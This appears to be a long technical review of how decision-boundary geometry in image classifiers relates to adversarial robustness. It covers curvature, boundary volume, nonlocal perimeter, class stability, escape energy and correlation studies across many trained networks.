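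These results are good evidence that the penalty makes networks more robust, but they don't show that lower curvature is the cause. The penalty may also shrink the gradient, which lengthens the adversarial distance in the same model. The curvature of the loss, like its gradient, can almost vanish just because the network is very confident, since H equals the matrix G from the Fisher metric within one linear piece of a ReLU network. Low curvature at the data is therefore convincing evidence of robustness only alongside attacks like these.

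*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent the overfitting common in adversarial training, where standard regularization techniques had failed.

### Estimating the volume of the boundary

With n input coordinates, the boundary is a surface of n − 1 dimensions, and its size is an (n − 1)-dimensional volume. Burfitt and colleagues estimate this volume from the thin tube of points within ε of the boundary. For small ε, the tube's volume is about 2ε times the boundary's. For example, a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions has an area of 4π, so with ε = 0.1 the estimated tube volume is 2.513. The true volume is 2.522. The difference comes from curvature, which Hermann Weyl included in an exact formula in 1939.

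To estimate the volume of the tube, Burfitt and colleagues

1. draw a random point from a chosen region of the input space,
2. run a one-step l∞ attack of size ε from that point,
3. count the point as inside the tube if the attack changes the predicted class,
4. repeat this 100,000 times and take the share of points inside.

The standard error of this share is at most 0.0016, regardless of the input's dimension. But the attack can miss a nearby boundary, so the method tends to underestimate the volume. Burfitt and colleagues warn that after long training many gradients become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, which makes the attack much less effective far from the data.

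Weyl's formula uses l2 distances, while the attack uses l∞ distances. Burfitt and colleagues argue that in high dimensions the ratio of l2 to l∞ distance is nearly constant for a randomly oriented flat boundary, so using l∞ distances only rescales the result. Their theorem puts this ratio at about 0.8, which is impossible because an l2 distance is never shorter than the corresponding l∞ distance. The formula is missing a factor of √n, and the correct value for CIFAR-10 is about 44. The ratio is still nearly constant for random orientations, but real boundaries aren't randomly oriented. If one network relies on a few pixels and another on many, their ratios will differ, and so will their measured volumes.

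They propose three regions from which to draw the points:

- The whole space of possible images, most of which look like noise.
- Small l∞ balls around the training images.
- Small l∞ balls around boundary points that lie on straight lines between training images of different classes.

They tested the method on ten networks trained at each of six dropout rates from 0 to 0.5. Dropout regularizes a network by randomly switching off units during training. They left out the results for the whole space, which were too noisy. In convolutional networks, the volume around the training images was usually lowest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the volume was lowest at about 0.3 and accuracy was best at 0.3 to 0.4. The volume between the classes generally rose with the dropout rate, even while accuracy improved.

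Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. On MNIST, the volume around the training images was again lowest near the best accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, that volume kept falling as dropout increased, and accuracy was highest where the volume between the classes peaked. These results don't support a general rule that a smaller boundary means better accuracy.

The experiments also don't test adversarial robustness. The closest measurement is the volume around the training images, which is the share of randomly perturbed training images whose class a one-step attack can change. But ε was at most 0.003, less than one step on the usual 256-level pixel scale. A network could have a tiny volume at this ε and still fail at the much larger radii used to measure robust accuracy.

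### Adversarial training as a penalty on perimeter

Counting the actual data near the boundary, instead of random points, gives a measure with an exact link to robustness. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, start from a decomposition for two classes:

adversarial risk = ordinary risk + nonlocal perimeter.

The ordinary risk is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The nonlocal perimeter is the share that it gets right but that a perturbation smaller than ε can push across the boundary. If a classifier gets 5% of inputs wrong and another 12% are classified correctly but lie less than ε from the boundary, its adversarial risk is 17%.

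The second term is called a perimeter because, for small ε, it is roughly ε times the size of the boundary, with each part weighted by the density of data there. It is nonlocal because it depends on the data density everywhere within ε of the boundary, not only on the boundary itself. Adversarial training, which minimizes the adversarial risk, therefore penalizes a long boundary only where it passes close to data.

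The decomposition is useful because it suggests other penalties of the same form. It doesn't make robustness easier to compute, since the nonlocal perimeter is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistically robust learning, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2022, counts an error on an input only if the classifier gets more than a fraction p of random perturbations of that input wrong. The perturbations can be drawn, for example, uniformly from a ball of radius ε. The method is meant to lose less clean accuracy than adversarial training does.

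Bungert and colleagues show that a classifier can have zero loss under this rule while mislabeling a data point. Suppose the data consist of one blue point and one red point. A classifier labels the ball around the blue point blue, except for a thin red spike that contains the blue point itself. If the spike fills less than a share p of the ball, the loss is zero even though the classifier gets one of its two data points wrong.

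They fix this by keeping the ordinary risk and changing only the perimeter. An input now counts as an error if the classifier misclassifies it or more than a share p of its perturbations. The classifier with the spike then has a loss of one half. They also replace the sudden threshold at p with a gradual penalty, min(t/p, 1), where t is the share of perturbations that the classifier gets wrong. With p = 0.1, a correctly classified input with 5% of its perturbations misclassified gets a penalty of 0.5. They prove that a best classifier exists for this gradual version, which they could not prove for the sudden threshold.

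As p grows without limit, the perimeter term vanishes and only the ordinary risk remains. Without the repair, the whole loss would vanish. As p approaches zero, the lowest achievable loss approaches that of adversarial training, under mild conditions on the perturbations. The best classifiers may still differ, as an example with three points on a line shows:

- Point A has class 0 and carries 2/5 of the probability.
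- Point B has class 0, carries 1/5, and is less than ε from A.
- Point C has class 1 and carries 2/5. Its ball overlaps B's ball but not A's.

Suppose a classifier assigns class 1 to C's ball and to the single point B, and class 0 to everything else. It gets only B wrong, so its probabilistic loss is 1/5, the lowest possible. But an attacker can move A exactly onto B, which raises the adversarial risk to 3/5. Random perturbations miss this attack because they have zero probability of landing on a single point. Bungert and colleagues address this by drawing some of the perturbations from nearby data points.

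In experiments, the repair made little consistent difference. With p = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 88.2% with the repair and 88.3% without it, and accuracy under PGD was below 0.2% in both cases. With p = 0.3, the repair raised accuracy under PGD from 7.2% to 11.8%, but with p = 0.5 that accuracy was about 2% with or without the repair. Bungert and colleagues don't expect either version to match adversarial training under attack.

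Bungert and colleagues also looked for real cases like the blue point by drawing 100 random perturbations of every CIFAR-10 image that the network misclassified. For most of these images, the network misclassified all 100 perturbations too, but for some it classified most of them correctly. The repaired method should prevent such cases in theory, but they were not clearly rarer with it. Bungert and colleagues attribute this to the use of sampled averages during training. The training used only 20 perturbations per image, which is too few to estimate a failure rate of 1%.

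### Where the boundary lies

A simple example shows why a boundary's shape and size need to be considered together with its location. Suppose the inputs fill two strips of a unit square, with the first coordinate between 0 and 0.4 for one class and between 0.6 and 1 for the other. The table compares three boundaries that classify every input correctly.

| Boundary | Length | Smallest distance to an input | Nonlocal perimeter at ε = 0.03 |
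|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line at 0.41 | 1 | 0.01 | 2.5% |
| Zigzag between 0.45 and 0.55 | 1.41 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Straight line at 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0% |

The line at 0.41 is shorter and flatter than the zigzag but less robust. It has the same length and curvature as the line at 0.5, which is the most robust of the three. The nonlocal perimeter distinguishes the two lines because it counts the inputs near the boundary.

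The boundary's shape matters more once the boundary is in the middle of the gap between the classes. Straightening the zigzag doubles its smallest distance to an input, because each bend brings it closer to one of the classes. A flatter boundary is therefore a sign of greater robustness when it also stays far from the data, as it did in the adversarially trained networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied.

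## The share of inputs and directions that are vulnerable

The nonlocal perimeter measures how many inputs lie within a fixed distance of the decision boundary. An input's adversarial distance is only the length of the shortest path from that input to the boundary, so it doesn't show how many other inputs are vulnerable or how many directions lead to a change of decision. A network may be vulnerable at almost every input but only in a tiny share of directions.

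### Random directions and the worst direction

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from an input, and let n be the unit vector pointing from the input straight to the boundary. Moving a distance t in a unit direction u brings the input t(u·n) closer to the boundary, so it crosses at t = r/(u·n). The squared coordinates of u add up to 1, so in d dimensions each averages 1/d for a random u, and u·n is typically about 1/√d in size. A typical random direction therefore meets the boundary at a distance of about r√d.

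For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. If the boundary is 0.25 away in the worst direction, it is about 14 away in a typical random direction. Half of all directions lead away from the boundary and never meet it, and only about 16% meet it within a distance of 14. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image, changes every pixel value by a quarter of its range.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bound the chance that a random perturbation crosses a flat boundary. If we draw the perturbation evenly from a ball of radius R around the input, the chance is at most

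½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as large as the adversarial distance, this is about one in ten million.

They tested the idea on small convolutional networks, training a separate one for each pair of classes in three datasets. For every correctly classified image, they tried 256 step sizes along the gradient of the loss, up to an l2 distance of 5, and recorded the smallest that changed the decision. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii up to ten times that distance. An image counted as vulnerable to noise if any of these perturbations changed the decision. They also tested two pretrained ImageNet networks.

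The table gives the results for images outside the training set. The first three rows are medians over several pairs of classes, and the noise columns include only images vulnerable to the attack.

| Dataset | Coordinates | Vulnerable to attack | Noise, 2 times as large | Noise, 5 times | Noise, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
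| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

A flat boundary explains the general pattern but not the exact numbers. On CIFAR-10, the largest noise should have changed the decision for at most about one image in 5,000, but it did so for 41%, probably because the attack tries a single direction and so overestimates the adversarial distance. If the boundary were at half the estimated distance, at least one of the 2,000 samples would almost certainly cross it. On Fashion-MNIST, the largest noise should have crossed a flat boundary for nearly every image, but it changed the decision for only 57%. The regions of the other class near those images must therefore be smaller than a flat boundary would make them.

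The exponential fall with dimension also depends on the noise having a fixed length. Noise of a fixed size per pixel grows in length in proportion to √d, which cancels the effect. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per coordinate, it crosses a flat boundary 0.25 away about 16% of the time in any number of dimensions. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that noise with a fixed l∞ size needs separate treatment, but they still conclude that defences based on random noise need exponentially many samples. But a defence that sets its noise level per pixel need not use more samples as the dimension grows.

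In their theory, a small gap between the classes hides the vulnerability. Suppose there is no gap, so the data fill a ball of radius 1 and the boundary cuts it in half, with one class on each side. In high dimensions, nearly all the points lie within a few multiples of 1/√d of the cut. Random noise of length R moves a point towards or away from the cut by about R/√d, which is on the same scale, so it changes about the same share of decisions however large d is.

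If the two halves are moved slightly apart, the noise still moves points by only about R/√d. This distance shrinks as d grows while the gap stays the same, so random noise almost never carries a point across the gap when d is large. But an attack only slightly larger than half the gap can change the decision at almost every point, though only in a very small share of directions.

Sutton and colleagues found that adding noise to the CIFAR-10 training images lowered accuracy considerably without significantly reducing vulnerability to the attack.

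### The distance to the boundary in each direction

*Neural Expansion* (2026) defines the generalization interval as the distance an input can move in a given direction before its class changes. The adversarial distance is the shortest interval over all directions.

The paper gives a lower bound for each direction. If the logits were exactly linear, moving a distance t in direction u would change them by tJu, where J is the Jacobian. The top logit's lead over any rival would then fall by at most t‖Ju‖₁, where ‖Ju‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Ju. If the linear approximation is wrong by at most e, the interval is at least

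(M(x) − e) / ‖Ju‖₁.

With an output margin of 3 and an error of at most 0.5, a direction with ‖Ju‖₁ = 5 has an interval of at least 0.5, and one with ‖Ju‖₁ = 0.01 has an interval of at least 250. Long intervals should be common, because trained networks respond to few directions. In one CIFAR-10 network, only 10 to 15 singular values of the Jacobian of the last hidden layer were clearly above zero.

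The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the error e stays small over the whole distance, and the MNIST experiments suggest that this matters. One unit of distance in these experiments is 56, the greatest distance between two inputs after normalization. In the trained network, the linear approximation of the last hidden layer stayed accurate for about 0.4 units in the most sensitive directions and 1.2 in the least sensitive. The average interval was 11.5, apparently in the same units. Intervals that long extend far beyond both the range of the approximation and the space of possible images, so the theorem can't account for them.

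In the same experiment, the average interval across directions rose from about 7 to 11.5 between the first and fiftieth passes through the training data, but the intervals along the most sensitive directions shrank. The adversarial distance depends on the shortest interval, so it can fall while the average rises.

### Class stability and the law of robustness

We can describe a whole dataset with one number by averaging the adversarial distance over all inputs. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg, Fono and colleagues call this average the class stability, S. It depends only on the decision boundary, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. They use it to extend the law of robustness, which Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021.

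The original law concerns models with smooth numerical outputs. If such a model has about as many parameters as training examples and fits noisy data almost perfectly, it must have a large Lipschitz constant. A smooth fit needs roughly nd parameters, where n is the number of examples and d the number of input dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million.

This version of the law can't apply directly to a classifier's decisions, because they jump from one class to another at the boundary and so have an infinite Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant of the logits is finite but depends on their scale. Von Berg and colleagues therefore replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability.

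Their theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant over most of the data. For a function g with Lipschitz constant L, the chance that g(x) differs from its average by t or more must be at most

2 exp( −d·t² / (2cL²) ),

where c is a constant that depends on the data. A uniform distribution on a sphere satisfies this, for example.

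Now take a finite set of two-class classifiers and let p be the logarithm of its size, which is roughly the number of parameters. Suppose p is at least n, and even the best classifier in the set has a true error rate R* of at least η, because of noisy labels, for example. If n is large enough, then with high probability every classifier whose training error is at most R* − η has

S < max{ (3K/η)·√(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d)·ln(6K/η)) },

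where K is a fixed constant. A training error that far below R* means that the classifier has fitted noise. When p is close to n, both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so such a classifier must be unstable in high dimensions. The bound only allows a stability that doesn't shrink with d when p is around nd.

The proof uses the signed distance to the boundary, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Isoperimetry limits how well such functions can match random labels, and high class stability keeps most inputs away from the jump at the boundary.

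But isoperimetry also limits stability regardless of the number of parameters. It implies that the signed distance stays within a few multiples of √(c/d) of its average for almost all inputs. If a classifier assigns half the inputs to each class, that average must be close to zero, so S can be at most a few times √(c/d). Greater stability requires either a classifier that gives nearly every input the same label or data in several separate clusters. Von Berg and colleagues mention in a footnote that their framework extends to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, which seems the more natural setting for accurate classification.

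They also prove a version for infinite sets of classifiers based on continuous scores. It replaces S with the average output margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. For two classes and one score, this ratio is the average certified radius.

The experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks of various widths, trained to at least 99% training accuracy. S was estimated by attacking each image at increasing radii until an attack succeeded, then averaging those radii over the images. In fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, S and the average certified radius both rose with width and then levelled off, as test accuracy did. The weight norms did not follow test accuracy. Stability also rose with width in networks whose units output only 0 or 1, for which the Lipschitz constant is not useful.

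These results fit the theory but don't test its threshold. Even the widest fully connected CIFAR-10 network, with eight hidden layers of 2,048 units, had about 36 million weights, while nd was 154 million. The threshold may be much lower in practice, since von Berg and colleagues suggest that d can stand for the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. If that dimension were 30, nd would be 1.5 million. The law also gives only a necessary condition, so a large network can still be unstable. In a test on artificial Gaussian data with a large variance, stability fell again in the widest networks.

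### Escape energy and vulnerable mass

Two classifiers can have the same class stability and respond very differently to a larger attack. Suppose classifier A's adversarial distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and classifier B's between 0.4 and 0.6, so both average 0.5. The table gives the share of inputs whose predicted class an ideal attack of each size could change.

| Attack size | Classifier A | Classifier B |
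|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 100% |

B is more robust against small attacks and A against large ones. Their robust accuracy is the same at a budget of 0.5, so measuring it only there would not reveal the difference. Raising the budget to 0.6 makes another 10% of A's inputs and another 50% of B's vulnerable.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) develops a general theory of such curves. The escape energy of an input is the size of the smallest allowed perturbation that takes it to the decision boundary, where both the measure of size and the set of allowed perturbations are chosen in advance. If size is the l2 norm and every perturbation is allowed, the escape energy is the adversarial distance. The escape set at budget δ contains every input whose escape energy is at most δ, and the vulnerable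 mass is the share of the data in that set.

Huang's main result about growth concerns a small increase in the budget, from δ to δ + t. It divides the data into components on which the escape energy behaves in a uniform way, and shows that the new vulnerable mass from each component lies between two constant multiples of t^γ, where

γ = (m − k)/β.

Here m is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, and k is the dimension of the base, the set of inputs with escape energy exactly δ. The exponent β describes how the energy rises away from the base. It rises in proportion to distance if β = 1 and to the square of distance if β = 2.

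In the ordinary case, the base has one dimension fewer than the data and the energy rises linearly, so γ = 1 and doubling the extra budget doubles the new mass. A and B both have γ = 1 at a budget of 0.5 and differ only in the constant, so the exponent alone doesn't determine how quickly a classifier fails.

Other exponents describe how a vulnerable region first appears. Suppose the data lie along a line, and the escape energy is 0.4 at one point and rises with the square of the distance from it. A budget of 0.41 reaches inputs within 0.1 of that point, and a budget of 0.44 reaches inputs within 0.2. The vulnerable mass grows like √t, where t is the budget in excess of 0.4, so γ = 1/2 and many inputs become vulnerable just after the budget passes 0.4. If the data instead fill three dimensions and the energy rises linearly from a single point, then γ = 3 and growth starts very slowly.

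The theorem covers almost every budget, but not 0.4, where the sudden onset occurs. Vulnerable mass never falls as the budget rises, so its slope is finite at almost every budget. An exponent below 1 would make the slope infinite, so such an exponent can occur only at exceptional budgets. The same calculation works at those budgets if the local assumptions hold there.

Huang also distinguishes whether a vulnerability exists from whether an attack can reach it. An attack follows information such as the gradient of the loss, which may not point towards the nearest part of the boundary. For each part of the attack's path, Huang gives a lower bound on how much the remaining escape energy falls per unit of distance. The bound is roughly the steepness of the escape energy times the cosine of the angle between the attack's direction and the best direction.

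For a flat boundary and l2 distance, the steepness is 1. An attack that moves at 60 degrees to the best direction then gets only half a unit closer to the boundary per unit travelled, so it needs a perturbation twice as long as the adversarial distance. At 90 degrees it gets no closer. An attack can therefore fail at a budget well above the adversarial distance.

The paper contains proofs but no experiments. Its results depend on twelve assumptions, which Huang discusses for common kinds of network but doesn't check on any trained one. It also gives no procedure for estimating the exponents, and measuring the exact curve would require computing the adversarial distance of every input. The theory is most useful for explaining why robust accuracy at a single radius is an incomplete measure of robustness.

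### Adversarial hypervolume

We can summarize a robust accuracy curve by the area under it from 0 up to a chosen largest budget. This area equals the average adversarial distance after capping each distance at that budget, with misclassified inputs counted as 0. With a largest budget of 0.5, the area is 0.375 for classifier A and 0.475 for classifier B. With a largest budget of 1, the area is 0.5 for both, so whether it distinguishes the classifiers depends on the largest budget chosen.

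*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, by Guo, Gong and colleagues, measures robustness using the network's confidence instead of its accuracy. The adversarial frontier is a curve showing the lowest confidence in the correct class that a perturbation of each size can produce. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under this curve. The paper approximates it by running PGD at several perturbation sizes and adding up the areas of the rectangles under the resulting points.

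Adversarial sparsity is the share of allowed perturbations that leave the decision unchanged. Like probabilistic robustness, it uses a single perturbation size and relates to the number of vulnerable directions, while the hypervolume tracks the worst perturbation found at each size.

One version measures confidence as the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable other class, or 0 if the other class is more probable. In real networks, this value falls gradually, so the area depends on the scale of the logits. If it stayed at 1 until the decision changed, the area for one input would equal its adversarial distance, capped at the largest budget. For the earlier linear classifier with ‖w‖ = 1 and an input 3 units from the boundary, the area up to the boundary is 1.71. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the area to 2.86, although the input is still 3 units from the boundary.

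The other version uses normalized cross-entropy,

1 + ln(p)/ln(K),

where p is the probability of the correct class and K is the number of classes. Guo and colleagues choose it because a negative value always means a misclassification. The reverse isn't true. With ten classes, a probability of 0.3 gives a value of 0.48, even if the network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.7. The hypervolume can therefore keep growing after the decision has changed.

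Guo and colleagues see an advantage in the hypervolume because it can show gains from weak defences, such as compressing an image before classifying it, when robust accuracy is too low to distinguish between these defences. Such a gain may mean only that the network's confidence falls more slowly before it makes the same mistake. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can circumvent these defences.

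Averages like this also hide rare failures. If 1% of classifier B's inputs moved from a distance of 0.5 to almost 0, its class stability would fall only from 0.5 to 0.495, while its smallest adversarial distance would fall from 0.4 to almost 0. The full curve would show that 1% of inputs are vulnerable to tiny attacks, but not which ones. If they all belonged to one rare class, the classifier could have an excellent curve despite having almost no robustness on that class.

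## Which measures track robustness in trained networks

Much of the evidence for these measures comes from experiments on a handful of networks. If the more robust of two networks also has the thicker boundary, the thickness may contribute to its robustness, or training may have produced both differences. Researchers have therefore checked whether a measure ranks large collections of networks in the same order as their robustness does.

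### What a fair comparison needs

The networks in a sample should differ in many aspects of training. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, the training method was the main influence on both the measured distance to the boundary and the measured curvature. If all the robust networks come from adversarial training and all the fragile ones from ordinary training, any property that adversarial training happens to change will look like a good predictor of robustness.

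The comparison also needs a stated target. Robust accuracy describes a network at one perturbation size, while adversarial distance describes a single input. The robust generalization gap compares a network's robust accuracy on training and test data. Suppose three networks have these results:

| Network | Robust accuracy, training data | Robust accuracy, test data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
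| B | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| C | 95% | 50% | 45 points |

B and C are equally robust on new images, even though C's gap is nine times as large. A has the smallest gap because it is not robust to begin with.

Finally, the attack must be strong enough that the measured robust accuracy is close to the true value, but some networks must remain fairly accurate under it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that AutoAttack pushes nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which leaves little difference by which to rank them.

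The usual statistic is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It is the share of network pairs that the measure and the target rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.79 means that about 90% of pairs agree, and a τ of 0 means that half do. Only the order counts, so a Lipschitz constant and its logarithm give the same τ.

### The comparison of 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight choices:

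- the architecture (a ResNet-18 or one of two larger WideResNets)
- the training method (ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES, or MART, another variant of adversarial training)
- the number of attack steps during training (1 or 10)
- the optimizer (stochastic gradient descent, with or without adversarial changes to the weights)
- the batch size (32, 64, 128 or 256)
- whether to crop and flip the training images
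- whether to use extra training data
- whether to stop training early

They measured robust accuracy with 10-step PGD at an l∞ radius of 8/255. The gap between training and test robust accuracy ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks reached 100% on the training data, but none exceeded 65% on the test data.

The study computed every measure on the training data and correlated it with the gap, then repeated the analysis with robust accuracy on the test data in place of the gap. The table gives τ across all the networks. The probability margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability among the other classes.

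| Measure | τ with gap | τ with test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Local Lipschitzness | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| KL divergence between clean and attacked outputs | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Probability margin, clean examples | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Probability margin, attacked examples | 0.79 | 0.60 |

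Local Lipschitzness is the largest ratio of output change to input change that PGD finds around each image, averaged over the images. PGD may miss the true maximum, so this measure can underestimate the true value. The product of spectral norms, which is the layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound, predicted neither target well, even among networks with the same architecture. This is unsurprising because the bound is usually loose.

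Kim and colleagues also tested more than 100 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The probability margins on clean and attacked examples correlated strongly with the gap on all three datasets. The input-gradient norm also predicted the gap consistently.

### What the signs mean

Networks with larger margins on attacked training examples had larger gaps, but this doesn't mean that larger margins are harmful. The attacked margin is positive exactly when the attack fails, so its average is close to a measure of robust accuracy on the training data, which is one of the two terms in the gap. Network C above would have a large attacked margin and a large gap, while A would have a negative margin and no gap. The same margin had a τ of 0.60 with robust accuracy on the test data, so networks with larger attacked margins were generally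 more robust on new images too.

Kim and colleagues go further and argue that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalization. Their evidence is that the networks with high test robustness had an average cross-entropy loss between 0.5 and 1.0 on attacked training images, rather than the lowest losses. This fits the usual pattern of overfitting, but it doesn't show that the margin is the cause, because the networks with the lowest losses also differed in other ways.

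The sign of the input-gradient norm's correlation also depends on the target. Networks with larger gradients had smaller gaps but slightly lower test robust accuracy. A gradient penalty could therefore make a network more robust and widen its gap at the same time.

The gap is also much easier to predict than robustness itself. Kim and colleagues fitted linear models to the networks whose average loss on attacked training images was at most 1.5. Each model used this loss and one other measure. The models explained 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap, but similar models explained only 4% to 48% of the variation in test robust accuracy. Predicting the gap well is therefore weak evidence that a measure can identify the more robust of two networks.

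### Why thickness works only in some groups

The near-zero correlation for boundary thickness conflicts with the original thickness experiments, in which thicker boundaries went with smaller gaps. Those experiments used only standard adversarial training. Kim and colleagues point to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend holds within each group but disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose we train six networks with two methods:

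| Training method | Boundary thickness | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 30 points |
| First | 0.6 | 20 points |
| First | 0.7 | 10 points |
| Second | 1.0 | 45 points |
| Second | 1.1 | 35 points |
| Second | 1.2 | 25 points |

Within each method, a thicker boundary always goes with a smaller gap, so τ is −1. But the second method produces both thicker boundaries and generally larger gaps. In 8 of the 15 pairs of networks, the network with the thicker boundary has the larger gap, and in the other 7 it has the smaller gap, so τ for all six networks is only 0.07.

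An earlier approach changed one training choice at a time and averaged the resulting correlations, but this gave erratic results for robust networks. When only the number of attack steps changed, the average τ for thickness was 0.07, with a standard deviation of 1.00. Each comparison involved two networks, and thickness and gap moved in the same direction about as often as in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues therefore also held one choice fixed and varied all the others.

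The average τ between thickness and gap was −0.17 with the training method fixed, and the correlation was strong only for standard adversarial training. But among networks with a loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, τ was −0.50 across all training methods and averaged −0.61 with the method fixed.

These figures suggest that differences between adversarial training methods explain only a small part of the change. Most of it came from leaving out networks that were not robust even on their training data. Such networks have small gaps for the same reason as network A, and ordinary training also tends to produce thin boundaries. Including these networks hides the opposite trend among the robust ones.

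Even that trend may mostly reflect how closely the networks fit their training data. When Kim and colleagues grouped networks into narrow bands of attacked training loss, each 0.1 wide, the average τ for thickness was just 0.06. A network that fits its attacked training images less closely is usually less confident, which makes its boundary thicker. It is also less robust on those images, so its robustness has less room to fall on new ones. Thickness can therefore correlate with the gap without adding any information beyond the training loss. The input-gradient norm did add information, with an average τ of −0.35 within these bands, the strongest of any measure.

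### Ranking inputs by their output margins

A measure can also rank the inputs of a single network by robustness. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) studied when the output margin ranks them correctly. They call a network margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the larger output margin also has the larger adversarial distance.

They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for detecting vulnerable inputs from their output margins. If it holds, then for every radius ε some threshold on the margin separates the inputs that a perturbation of size ε can flip from those it can't. If it fails, some input has a larger margin than another but a smaller adversarial distance. Suppose two inputs have margins of 2 and 3 and adversarial distances of 0.05 and 0.03, respectively. At ε = 0.04 only the second input is vulnerable,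 but any threshold that flags a margin of 3 also flags a margin of 2.

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee margin consistency. It limits how large the margin can be at a given adversarial distance, but not how small. If the difference between two logits has a Lipschitz constant of 1, an input at distance 1 from the boundary can have a margin of 0.9 while an input at distance 2 has a margin of 0.1.

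Ngnawé and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks, most of them from RobustBench. They estimated adversarial distances with FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. As a check, they used these distances to compute robust accuracy at 8/255, and the results differed from AutoAttack's by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. The table gives τ between output margin and adversarial distance.

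| Dataset and norm | Networks | τ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 19 | 0.68 to 0.82, with exceptions at 0.28 and 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, l∞ | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged 13% to 33% of the others in most networks. In the two exceptions, it flagged more than 82% of the others, which made it almost useless for those networks.

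Both exceptions were trained with methods that try to increase adversarial distance directly, but two networks are too few to show that this is the cause. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. For the two exceptions, they trained a small network to predict adversarial distance from the last hidden layer. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62, so the hidden layer contained information about distance that the output margin didn't reflect.

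Margin consistency does not measure how robust a network is. The network with a τ of 0.43 had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, while another with a τ of 0.75 had 36.9%. The results cover only adversarially trained networks. In ordinary networks, nearly every input is vulnerable at these radii, so there is less reason to rank the inputs.

These correlations also apply to Lipschitz certificates that use one global constant. Such a certificate divides every output margin by the same number, so it ranks inputs as the margin does, however loose the constant is. At a τ of 0.75, about one pair of inputs in eight is in the wrong order. A local measure such as path length or image size could improve the ranking only by correcting these pairs.

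### Effective dimensionality

Some researchers have looked for predictors in the space of weights instead of inputs or outputs. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which changing the weights noticeably affects the loss. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, it equals

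λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + …,

where z is a positive constant. An eigenvalue much larger than z adds almost 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds almost 0. With z = 1, eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.1 give an effective dimensionality of about 2.

Khachaturov and Mullins compared effective dimensionality with relative robust accuracy, which is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. Across several network families on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, networks with lower effective dimensionality generally kept more of their accuracy under PGD, AutoAttack and random noise. The main exceptions were the ResNets on ImageNet and the VGG networks on the CIFAR datasets.

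They then compared training methods on three architectures, using the training framework of Kim and colleagues. Adding adversarial changes to the weights lowered effective dimensionality by 19% to 24% on average, and also adding extra data lowered it by 29% to 31%. After they removed outliers, mainly poorly trained networks, a linear fit on effective dimensionality explained at least 73% of the variation in relative robust accuracy for each architecture. A drop of 10 in effective dimensionality was associated with an increase of about 5.5 percentage points in relative robust accuracy.

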